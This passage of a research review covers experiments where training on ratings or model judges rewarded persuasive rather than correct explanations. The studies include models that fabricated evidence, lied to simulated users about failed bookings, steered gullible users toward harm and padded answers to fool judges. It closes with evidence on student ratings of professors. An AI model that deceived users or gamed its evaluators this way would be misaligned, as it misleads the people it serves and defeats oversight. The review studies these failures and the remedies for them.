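| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers themselves barely improved, and with the general reward model they were correct slightly less often than before. The last column gives the false positive rate, which Wen and colleagues report rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 percentage points for programming.

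With the task-specific reward model, people's judgments ended up less accurate than random guessing. Approval rose much less than false positives did, so people probably also rejected more of the right answers. They had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas the AI judges in Cai and colleagues' study mostly became more lenient.

Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In each of the three settings, at least 71% of the evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained.

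The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but after training the made-up evidence was more relevant and the arguments were more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which was easy to spot. The programs also became harder to read after training. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. The trained model's program was tangled and passed only 27%, but it passed every test the evaluators thought of.

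When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, correctness rose and false positives rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong programs with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model.

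### What the reward model could not check

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of this result may come from flaws in the training setup. They had planned to build on the study and noticed the flaws while repeating the reading experiment.

The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. It couldn't check whether an argument was true, so it could reward little except how convincing the argument sounded. An appendix to Wen and colleagues' paper lists these inputs, but the main text doesn't mention that the passage is missing.

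During training, the answering model saw only the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each passage, out of an average of about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6% of those for training and 86.4% of those for validation lacked enough information to settle the questions. The answering model could therefore usually only guess and then make the guess sound good. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

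The programming setup had milder versions of these problems. It cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases, and its limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

They re-ran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. With the original setup, reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full passage, which meant switching to Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts much longer inputs. They also had the answering model reason before choosing an answer, and used new prompts that marked which quotes really came from the passage. After these changes, accuracy after training was above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original study.

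To isolate the effect of the passage, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and most of the other changes but again removed or shortened the passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the large improvement depended on having the full passage. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, even though the reward model still couldn't check anything. The original decline must therefore have depended partly on the older model or the prompts.

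They did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how convincing the new model's wrong answers would be. If 28% of its answers were wrong and people still approved 70% of those, about 20% of all its answers would be both wrong and approved, compared with about 22% for the original model before training. Better accuracy could offset more persuasive mistakes, although each mistake would be harder to catch.

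Chandna and colleagues also published a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say the flaws were part of the design. They left the passage out of the reward model's input to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. The judges in Khan and colleagues' debate study couldn't read the story either. Wen and colleagues never told the model to deceive anyone, never trained it on examples of deception and never explicitly rewarded deception. They add that many companies shorten inputs because they can't afford to train on long ones.

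The comparison with the debate study is weak because judges there had verified quotes and often an opponent's argument, while this reward model had neither. The critique raises doubt about whether a competent developer would train a model this way, but people did approve more wrong answers after training. The reading results show what can happen when a judge can't check the answers and the model usually can't work them out either, but not how often this happens in normal training. The programming results are more reliable, though nobody has re-run those experiments with the problems fixed.

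A judge who can't check the output is less unusual when the output is an explanation. A loan officer, for example, can't see inside the bank's AI system, which is the information problem that Lang and colleagues analyze. A language model that explains the system's decisions may not have access to the real reasons either.

### Sycophancy in ordinary training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary training by measuring *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They used three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. One test measured how often a model gave up a right answer when the user objected, another how often it shared the user's opinions, and a third how readily it validated people who asked for personal advice.

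Training on people's preferences is usually suspected of causing sycophancy, but it raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already there when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers. One model, Tülu 3, agreed with users' opinions 85% of the time before preference training and 92% afterwards, but the rate at which it abandoned right answers under pressure fell from 51% to 45%.

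This is mildly reassuring, but agreeing with a user is different from convincing her of something false. These models also learned from fixed sets of compared answers, so they couldn't keep trying new answers on a reward model until they found its weaknesses.

### Feedback from users

Paid evaluators mostly judge conversations they took no part in, so the model has no information about them and can only learn what evaluators in general approve of. Developers can also train on feedback from users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, as OpenAI did for a version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in 2025 for being too flattering. A user's messages can reveal what she is like, so a model trained this way can learn to respond differently to different kinds of users.

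Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with other language models playing the users. (Carroll later co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues.) The experiment started with Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the scenarios. The simulated users rated their conversations with it thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers adjusted it to favor the conversations that users liked, repeating this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

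In one scenario, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give negative feedback when told about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In a therapy scenario, users felt tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. The researchers had some users reward the model for encouraging them and the rest reward it for sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It encouraged them to do the harmful thing and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to single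 them out when the researchers removed that hint.

Averages hide this kind of behavior. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% of such users scored the same as the original. Similarly, if a bank's explanations lowered scores on a quiz of understanding from 70% to 20% for one officer in fifty and had no effect on the others, the average would fall by only one percentage point.

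Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed in examples from ordinary safety training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did make the models look better on the standard tests. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead, which is harder to detect because users don't later discover that a booking is missing.

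The training also changed how the model explained itself. When Williams and colleagues let it write out private reasoning before answering, it almost always justified encouraging harmful behavior as good for the user, though they had not trained it on such reasoning. When they later asked it to explain a harmful answer, it usually presented the answer as harmless. So a developer who asks a model like this to explain its advice may get another misleading answer.

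No real people took part, and the researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment can't show how many real users would do so. It does suggest that training can find such users even if there are few of them.

### Rewarding a change of mind

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded persuasion directly. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and had a list of the evidence, which the larger model playing the juror couldn't see. After each of three rounds, the juror estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty, and the prosecutor's reward was essentially how much this estimate had risen by the end.

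The instructions told the prosecutor to be honest. They also told the juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so the juror had little reason to suspect a made-up claim. The researchers had the list, so they could find such claims.

A skeptical juror started with an estimate of 10%. The two untrained models raised it by 37 and 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, to 96%. The number of made-up claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In one theft case, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub.

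The trained models also made up more claims when they tried to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to follow nutrition advice, two settings outside their training.

The techniques associated with the largest changes in the juror's estimate included making up evidence, distorting real evidence, telling the juror what to believe, and arguing logically. The reward depended only on the size of the change, not on whether the technique was honest.

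Some of the false claims may not have been lies, because training seems to have made the models less able to tell when they had made something up. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their made-up claims were true, given the evidence on the list. As training went on, the models accepted more of the same false claims as true, especially when they answered as the prosecutor.

To keep the models persuasive but honest, the researchers then tried a prompt that defined 31 permitted techniques and 11 forbidden ones, such as making things up. Before any reinforcement learning, the prompt reduced the number of forbidden techniques per trial by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. Training the models first on demonstration transcripts without forbidden techniques reduced the number further. But when the researchers then rewarded persuasion, the models soon returned to the forbidden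 techniques, although their written reasoning sometimes identified which techniques the prompt prohibited.

Adding a penalty to the reward worked better. An auditing model compared the prosecutor's arguments with the list of evidence and subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden technique it found, a large penalty given that the juror's estimate can rise by at most 1. With the prompt and the penalty, the number of forbidden techniques fell by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. When the models also started from demonstrations by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 72% and 61%. The models still became more persuasive, though less so than without the penalty. This combination gave the best balance of persuasion and honesty, similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

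The penalty was better at stopping models from pressuring the juror than at stopping them from distorting the facts. The researchers also trained the models to recognize made-up claims. The models became almost perfect at this, but used forbidden techniques about as often as before.

The same auditing model set the penalties and measured the results, so the trained models might have learned to hide forbidden techniques from it. Wei and colleagues had people check its verdicts on 30 transcripts, including some from models trained with the penalty, and the people agreed with it 95% of the time. The auditing model could judge the transcripts because, unlike the juror, it could see the evidence. Someone auditing explanations of a credit model would likewise need to know what the credit model had based its decision on.

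### When the score rises and accuracy collapses

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used a language model as the judge in a task where accuracy could be tracked throughout training. A small model, Qwen3-4B, solved grade-school math problems. The judge read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to "Yes". In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B judged its own solutions.

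At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the researchers rewarded the model for matching the true answers. A developer who stopped there would have concluded that the judge was a good substitute for true answers. When the researchers continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Some solutions filled up with empty phrases, such as the claim that the only logical conclusion was that the answer was correct, and others just repeated the final answer over and over.

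Averaging the verdicts of four different judge models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. The trained model learned to use phrases that most of the judges approved, because the judges shared a bias toward confident assertions.

A developer who looks only at the reward can't see this happening. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain why for a simplified case in which a fixed judge accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of answers the judge accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* rises from 60% to 80% while *q* rises from 20% to 50%, the reward goes up by a third, but the share of correct answers falls from 48% to 40%.

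Moya and colleagues prove that *q* can't be determined from the training record. Training depends only on the judge's verdicts, so the same record could result whether all the accepted answers were right or half of them were wrong. They also prove that no method that uses only this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Such a guarantee requires outside information, such as an audit that determines whether some of the accepted answers are correct. In an experiment with a language model, their method for using such audits reversed a decline in correctness.

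Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the true answers to some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training with answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly with answers to 1%.

Using the logarithm of the judge's probability as the reward may help explain why so few true answers were enough. Suppose the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for an honest, correct solution and 0.99 for a wrong solution with an empty phrase in it. When the judge has the true answer, it gives the correct solution 0.99 and the wrong one 0.001. The wrong solution's reward is therefore about 0.095 higher than the correct one's on each problem where the judge doesn't have the answer, and about 6.9 lower on each problem where it does. On average, the wrong solution gets less reward once the judge has the answers to more than about 1.4% of the problems. If the reward were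 the probability itself, the threshold would be about 8%.

This remedy also depends on the model being unable to tell which problems the judge can check. In the math experiment, all the problems looked alike. If a bank's practice systems with planted rules looked different from its real one, the explainer could learn to explain the practice systems accurately but give explanations of everything else that were persuasive whether or not they were accurate.

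Even rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't ensure that its explanations are honest. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave models each problem with its correct answer during training, then with a random answer during testing. Models rewarded for correct answers tended to argue for whatever answer they were given. They trained another model on the judge's assessment of whether the whole solution led logically from the question to the answer. This model mostly ignored the random answers and got over 80% of the problems right. But this judge was a language model too, so longer training might have taught the model to fool it as well.

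## Experiments that train explanations on a reader's accuracy

A developer can also reward an explanation based on whether its reader answers a question correctly. The question is one the developer knows the answer to, such as whether a solution is correct or what a system will do next. An explanation that persuades the reader of something false then gets no reward, even if the reader liked it.

Training needs far more answers than people can easily supply, so the reader is usually another language model. Most of these experiments therefore assume that explanations helpful to a model also help a person.

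### The prover-verifier game

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its work hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model this way on grade-school math. It got more problems right, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where people most need to check its work.

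To keep the solutions readable, the researchers set up a game between two models. A *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* estimates whether each one is correct. In its helpful role, the prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for convincing solutions that are wrong.

In each round, the researchers first use the known answers to train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and then they train the prover against it. The next verifier also trains on the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, so it should catch errors that the previous one missed. In Wen and colleagues' study, by contrast, the reward stayed the same while the model learned the reward's weaknesses.

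Ideally, the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier always accepts them (*completeness*), while the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a similar prover could write (*soundness*). Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has both properties at equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its strategy, though real models only approximate this.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing errors. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, people could check them about as well as the original model's solutions. But the helpful prover's math accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model rewarded for correctness alone. The researchers call this shortfall a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*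 (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model rewarded only for correctness.

The main human study collected nearly 16,000 judgments from 75 people, but it tested only the helpful prover and the models it was compared with, none of which had learned to mislead. The claim that people found the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot in later rounds comes from a pilot with 10 people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results, and the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

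The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, training in the game became unstable and the solutions were poor. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect that a very small verifier can't check solutions and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, but they may also have chosen poor settings for these runs.

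A reader who can check a solution may still not know how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues make this distinction and suggest that one model could solve the problem while another writes up the solution for people. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check, while keeping the solver's final answer.

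The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. The ordinary game, with one prover doing both jobs, reached 22.3%, perhaps partly because that prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution. Separating the two jobs largely removed the loss of accuracy, but nobody has tested whether people find the translations easier to check. The translator can also justify an answer with steps that the solver never took.

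### Training a model to describe itself

An explanation can also help a reader predict the model that wrote it. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to make their descriptions of themselves match their behavior. They ask a model a general question, such as how it handles requests involving discrimination, and it answers with a rule. Separately, they give it a specific request of that kind, and it responds. The model produces the rule and the response without access to the other. The reward measures how well the rule fits the response.

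Suppose the model says it refuses such requests but complies with one. Training can raise the score by changing the stated rule to include the exception, which the researchers call *explanation training*, or by changing the response to a refusal, which they call *behavior training*. They also tried a mixture of the two.

The score is easiest to define for coin flips. The researchers taught a model to imitate 100 biased coins and asked it to state each coin's chance of heads. The score was the logarithm of the probability that a coin with the stated bias would produce the model's own flips. If the model produces seven heads and three tails, stating a 70% chance of heads gives a score of 7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3, or about −6.1. Stating 30% gives about −9.5, so training favors the more accurate statement.

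On ten coins left out of this training, the match between the stated biases and the model's flips (*R*²) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A perfect match would score 1, and stating the average bias every time would score 0. Training on the true biases of the other coins gave a similar score, 0.62.

There is no formula for checking whether a response follows a rule written in English, so for requests that a model might refuse, Pres and colleagues used a jury of language models, each judging from a different ethical outlook. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read the trained model's rules and wrote new requests that the trained model should refuse if the rules were accurate. The model refused 36% of such requests before explanation training and 92% after. It still complied with 99% of the requests that it should accept according to its rules.

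On a standard test, behavior training cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 15% to 0.5%, though the model also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) applied a similar idea to the reasoning that models write before they answer. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one answer. They then rewarded reasoning that let another model predict what the answer would have been without the hint.

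In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her, and its reasoning mentioned her opinion but not its effect on the answer. After training, the model gave the same answer, but it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would adjust its response to fit her view, so a reader could see why it agreed.

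The reader caught 87% of hint-driven answers on a set of logic questions, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The method worked much less well for hints *against* an answer. When Hase and Potts changed the questions in more general ways instead of adding hints, the reader's predictions improved by only about 2 percentage points.

### Does making a model predictable count as gaming?

Pres and colleagues had Gemini predict whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without its rules. The table gives the results, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

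| Model | Right without the rules | Right with the rules | Errors removed by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.0% | 71% | −9% |
| After explanation training | 73.2% | 95% | 81% |
| After behavior training | 78.5% | 72% | −29% |

Behavior training made the model easier to predict, but only for a reader who ignored its rules. The researchers think this is because the original rules were vague. Training the model to fit a vague rule pushed it toward the cautious behavior an outsider would expect from any well-trained model, and knowing the rule didn't improve on that expectation.

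Hase and Potts found a similar effect by comparing their reader with one that saw the model's answer but not its reasoning. In two of eight comparisons, predictions improved because the model's answers had become easier to guess, and the reasoning helped no more than before.

A developer who presented these gains as evidence of better explanations would be wrong, even if nobody meant to game the score. But making a system more predictable can also improve people's understanding of it. If the bank replaced its AI with the rule "reject anyone with debts above 40% of income", it might make worse loans, but the officers could predict every decision and would know the reason for it.

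If the bank wants to know whether its explanations are good, it should count only the improvement over predictions made without them. If it wants officers to know what the system will do, it can legitimately use a simpler system, provided it also measures what it gives up. Pres and colleagues found that scores on a general knowledge test stayed within about two points, but warn that this kind of training may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

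Other ways of raising the consistency score are plainly gaming. A model could give "be safe" as its principle, which fits almost any response and tells the reader very little. In the researchers' experiments, models' rules often became this vague. To prevent this, the researchers asked for specific conditions for refusing and chose jurors with conflicting outlooks, who would be less likely to agree on a vague rule.

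These measures weren't enough for a second model, Qwen3-8B, which rarely refused anything. A vague rule fitted its responses as well as a precise one, so explanation training barely rewarded precision. A bank would have the same problem if it trained explanations only on applications that its system approved.

### Readers that don't need the explanation

A model reader may predict accurately without using the explanation. Poché and colleagues tested this with systems that classify texts, such as short biographies sorted by the person's profession. A model reader had to predict the system's output on new texts, and the researchers varied whether the reader saw examples of the system's outputs and explanations of them.

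Like Hase and Bansal, they used equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly classified texts, so always giving the true category would score only 50%. But on several collections of texts, readers that knew only the task and the names of the categories scored above 70%. To reach 70%, a reader that was right about all the correctly classified texts would also have to predict 40% of the system's errors. Model readers apparently make many of the same mistakes as the systems they are predicting, so they can score well without understanding those systems, even on a test designed to reveal reliance on the true answer.

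Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly. Three of the four model readers showed small gains, and the fourth showed the reverse. In one test with the categories dentist, physician and surgeon, one explanation method associated dentists with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that category. Both methods led to an average score of 71.2%.

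This doesn't prove that the readers ignored the explanations, because the explanations may have contained little they could use. The readers were fairly small models, with at most 15 billion parameters, and didn't reason before answering. Larger models might behave differently.

One way to stop readers from solving the task themselves is to replace the category names with labels like "Class 0". Readers then have to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that deliberately gave only the name of the hidden category, for example by associating Class 0 with "surgeon". It didn't describe how the system recognized surgeons, yet it scored higher than every real method based on similar lists of concepts.

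The researchers recommend including such an empty explanation in every test with hidden names, because a real method that scores no higher may be succeeding only by revealing the names. They also recommend using several different model readers, more cases where the system is wrong, and tasks the readers can't easily solve on their own.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

Naming the hidden category is an example of label leakage. Suppose a model reader predicts the bank system's verdicts on 100 applications, first without explanations and then with them. Eighty explanations begin with "Unfortunately" or "We are pleased", which reveals the verdict. The other twenty discuss only the applicant's finances and are slightly misleading.

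| Explanations | Right without them | Right with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 that reveal the verdict | 48 | 80 | 40 points |
| 20 that don't | 12 | 11 | −5 points |
| All 100 | 60 | 91 | 31 points |

The overall gain of 31 points looks impressive, but it comes entirely from the opening words.

In 2020, Hase, Zhang, Xie and Bansal proposed a correction called *leakage-adjusted simulatability*. A second reader tries to name the verdict from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then average the two with equal weight. In this example, the adjusted gain is (40 − 5)/2, or 17.5 points.

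The correction keeps the leaking explanations because good explanations often reveal the verdict. For example, "The system rejects anyone with debts above 40% of income, and his are 55%" reveals the rejection, but it also states a rule that the reader can apply to other people. The adjusted score doesn't separate this kind of leak from "Unfortunately", so training on it would still reward some leakage.

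Pruthi and colleagues (2022) instead trained a "student" model on past cases with explanations, then had it predict new cases without them. The student can no longer look for the word "Unfortunately" in an explanation, but it can still use the debt rule if it has learned it. Colin and colleagues used the same safeguard with people by hiding the heatmaps during the test.

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) used model readers to compare three kinds of highlighting in tasks such as checking a claim against evidence. The highlights marked single words, pairs of words (one from the claim and one from the evidence), or pairs of phrases. Sun trained a separate reader on each kind and kept the number of different words highlighted the same for all three. Pairs of phrases helped the readers most.

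These readers could still see the highlights during the test. Sun argues that leakage is not a concern because highlights contain only words from the original text. But the choice of words can reveal the answer, for example if a system highlights "excellent" whenever it classifies a review as positive.

The thesis treats the readers' scores as an estimate of how useful the highlights would be to people, citing earlier work that found the two correlated. But each reader had the same design as the system it was predicting, so it may have picked up patterns that a person would miss. Pairs of phrases are therefore reasonable to test on people, but these results don't show that people would learn most from them.

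### Does what helps a model help a person?

Most of this research doesn't test the assumption. Kim and Lee, Pres and colleagues, Hase and Potts, and Poché and colleagues used only models as readers, as did Sun in this comparison.

Kirchner and colleagues provide the best evidence for it. Their verifier was trained on correct answers, without any human judgments, yet people found the helpful prover's solutions easier to check as training went on. The problems were grade-school math, where a solution breaks down into steps that both a person and a small model can follow. People only had to say whether a solution was correct, so we don't know whether they could have solved a similar problem afterwards.

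*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared model readers with human readers more directly. Its participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a Reddit post. Each post came with a short list of features to look for, but no verdict on who had written it.

Volunteers first made 21,263 judgments using lists from untrained models and were right only 51.3% of the time. The researchers used these judgments to train a simulator that estimated how likely people were to call a post AI-written after reading a given list. They then trained a model to write lists that would make the simulated person more likely to be right. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with judgments from a language model told to act as a person.

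In a new experiment with 693 people, participants were right 63.7% of the time with lists trained on human judgments, 55.1% with lists trained on the model's judgments, and 51.0% with lists trained on a model judge's preferences. Model judgments and preferences were therefore poor substitutes for human judgments in training the lists.

The likely reason is that the model acting as a person judged 76.4% of cases correctly, much better than people did. It could often recognize AI writing without clues, so its judgments revealed little about which clues would help someone who couldn't. Similarly, Poché and colleagues' readers could often predict the system's output without an explanation. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier was much weaker than the prover, which may be why solutions it could check were also easier for hurried people to check. But making a model reader weaker doesn't guarantee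 that it will resemble a person, and Kirchner and colleagues' weakest verifiers didn't work at all.

Everyone in Shu and colleagues' final experiment had a list, so the results don't show how much having one helped. The lists could also hint at the answer. For the same AI-written post, one list might mention "neatly balanced emotional contrasts", which suggests a machine wrote it, and another might mention informal, emotional language, which suggests a person did.

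The model writing the lists may therefore have learned to infer who wrote each post and hint at the answer. People who followed the hints would be right more often without getting any better at recognizing AI writing. To find out whether people had learned anything, the researchers would need to test them on new posts without the lists.

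## Field evidence: teachers and chatbots rewarded by ratings

Nearly all colleges in North America ask students to rate their professors, and administrators use the ratings to decide whom to hire, promote and pay more. Explaining is part of a professor's job, so college records show what kind of teaching earns high ratings when careers depend on them. Some records also track students for years, much longer than any experiment described so far.

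### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Professors are hard to compare because students usually choose their courses. If the best students pick a particular professor, her classes will do well however she teaches. Carrell and West (2010) avoided this problem in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* by using the records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random in its required courses.

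All introductory calculus students follow the same syllabus and take the same exams. Each professor grades one question for all the students, so a lenient professor can't raise only her own students' scores. Afterwards, even humanities majors have to take more mathematics and engineering, again with randomly assigned professors.

Carrell and West could therefore measure each calculus professor by how well her students did in calculus and how well the same students did in later courses that build on it, after allowing for differences in the students' backgrounds. The later courses work like a transfer test, because students face new material without the professor who taught them calculus.

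Professors made a real but small difference to both results. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised a student's score by about 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. But the professors whose students did best in calculus were mostly not the ones whose students did best later, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.68. Less experienced instructors without a doctorate tended to get better results in calculus and worse results afterwards.

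Students' ratings agreed more with the calculus results than with the later results. Professors' ranks in the ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with their ranks for calculus results and −0.31 with their ranks for later results. The professor who came last for later results was sixth in the ratings and seventh for calculus results.

The correlation of −0.68 is uncertain. The same statistical model estimates how much the two effects vary and how they vary together, and those estimates imply a correlation of only about −0.15, which is not significantly different from zero. The safer conclusion is that calculus results predicted later results poorly, not that better calculus results predicted worse later ones. The negative link between ratings and later results depends on the same estimates of each professor's effect, so it deserves similar caution.

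Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Professors had a copy of the exam in advance and had to decide how closely to teach to it. The less experienced ones may have kept to what the exam covered, while the more experienced ones spent time on ideas that became useful only later.

### Why students might mark down good teaching

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi, an Italian university that teaches mainly economics and management. They studied students who entered in 1998, whom the university randomly assigned to a class for each compulsory course. Classes in the same course and degree program had the same syllabus and exam questions.

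When a teacher was one standard deviation better at raising students' grades in later courses, students rated the teaching about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. When the researchers instead used grades in the teacher's own course, teachers with better results got higher ratings. Students filled in the questionnaires before the exam, so they weren't simply thanking teachers for good marks they had already received.

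Braga and colleagues suggest that good teachers make students work harder, and that students rate a course partly by how unpleasant the work was. The work is hardest for the weakest students, who may therefore give low ratings to the teachers they learn the most from. In line with this, ratings agreed better with teachers' effectiveness in classes with more high scorers on the admission test. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, although the questionnaire asked about the whole course.

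The same thing may have happened to the Harvard physics students who learned more from an active class but felt they had learned less. The Bocconi ratings, though, came from ordinary courses, and the researchers measured learning by students' grades in later courses.

### Good teaching and easy grading

A professor's students can get good grades because they learned a lot or because she grades generously. *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021) separates the two at the US Naval Academy, which also assigns first-year students to instructors at random. In calculus, chemistry and physics, students take a common final exam that their own instructor doesn't grade, but the instructor has some control over the course grade.

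Instructors whose students did well on the common exam also saw them do well in the next course. But among instructors whose students had similar exam scores, those who gave higher course grades had students who did worse in the next course. Insler and colleagues think easy grades mislead students about how difficult a subject is and how much work it requires.

The exam results conflict with those from the Air Force Academy, where success in calculus didn't carry over to later courses. This is possibly because the Air Force professors had seen the exam in advance and could prepare students for its questions, but neither study tests this. How well an exam measures lasting knowledge can vary between institutions, even when the students and courses are similar.

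The researchers also collected reviews from RateMyProfessors, a website where students rate an instructor's overall quality and difficulty. Students of highly rated instructors did worse in the next course. But among instructors rated equally difficult, students of those with higher overall ratings did slightly better. Students of more difficult instructors also did better, and difficulty mattered about four times as much as the overall rating.

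These ratings are not representative, because anyone can post a review and people with strong opinions are more likely to do so. Still, they suggest that students notice good teaching but also reward instructors for being easy, and that easiness can outweigh teaching quality. A bank that asks its loan officers to rate explanations could also ask how much effort each explanation took to follow, and compare only explanations that took about the same effort.

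### The average over many courses

Random assignment is rare, so most research on ratings relies on large courses in which different teachers teach parallel sections. Researchers check whether the sections that rate their teacher highly also do well on a common exam. In 1981, Cohen combined 68 such studies and found an average correlation of 0.43 between ratings and exam scores. Universities have often cited this figure as proof that ratings measure teaching.

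Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that small studies inflated the reported correlation between teachers' ratings and their students' learning. Most of the studies covered ten course sections or fewer, and some covered only five. With five sections, a correlation has to be above about 0.88 to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.20 for a hundred sections. If journals prefer significant results, they will publish small studies mainly when those studies greatly overestimate the correlation. Several small studies reported correlations around 0.9, but the largest study, with 190 sections, reported 0.04.

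Uttl and colleagues collected 97 studies and estimated what the correlation would be without this bias. They also looked separately at studies that accounted for students' prior knowledge or ability.

| Studies included | Average correlation | Corrected for small-study bias |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 34 that adjusted for prior knowledge or ability | 0.16 | −0.06 |

Uttl and colleagues conclude that ratings and learning are unrelated, which is probably too strong. If each section has 20 students and teachers differ as little as they did at the Air Force Academy, a section's average exam score depends mostly on which students happen to be in it. Even ratings that measured each teacher's effect perfectly would then correlate with those averages at only about 0.23.

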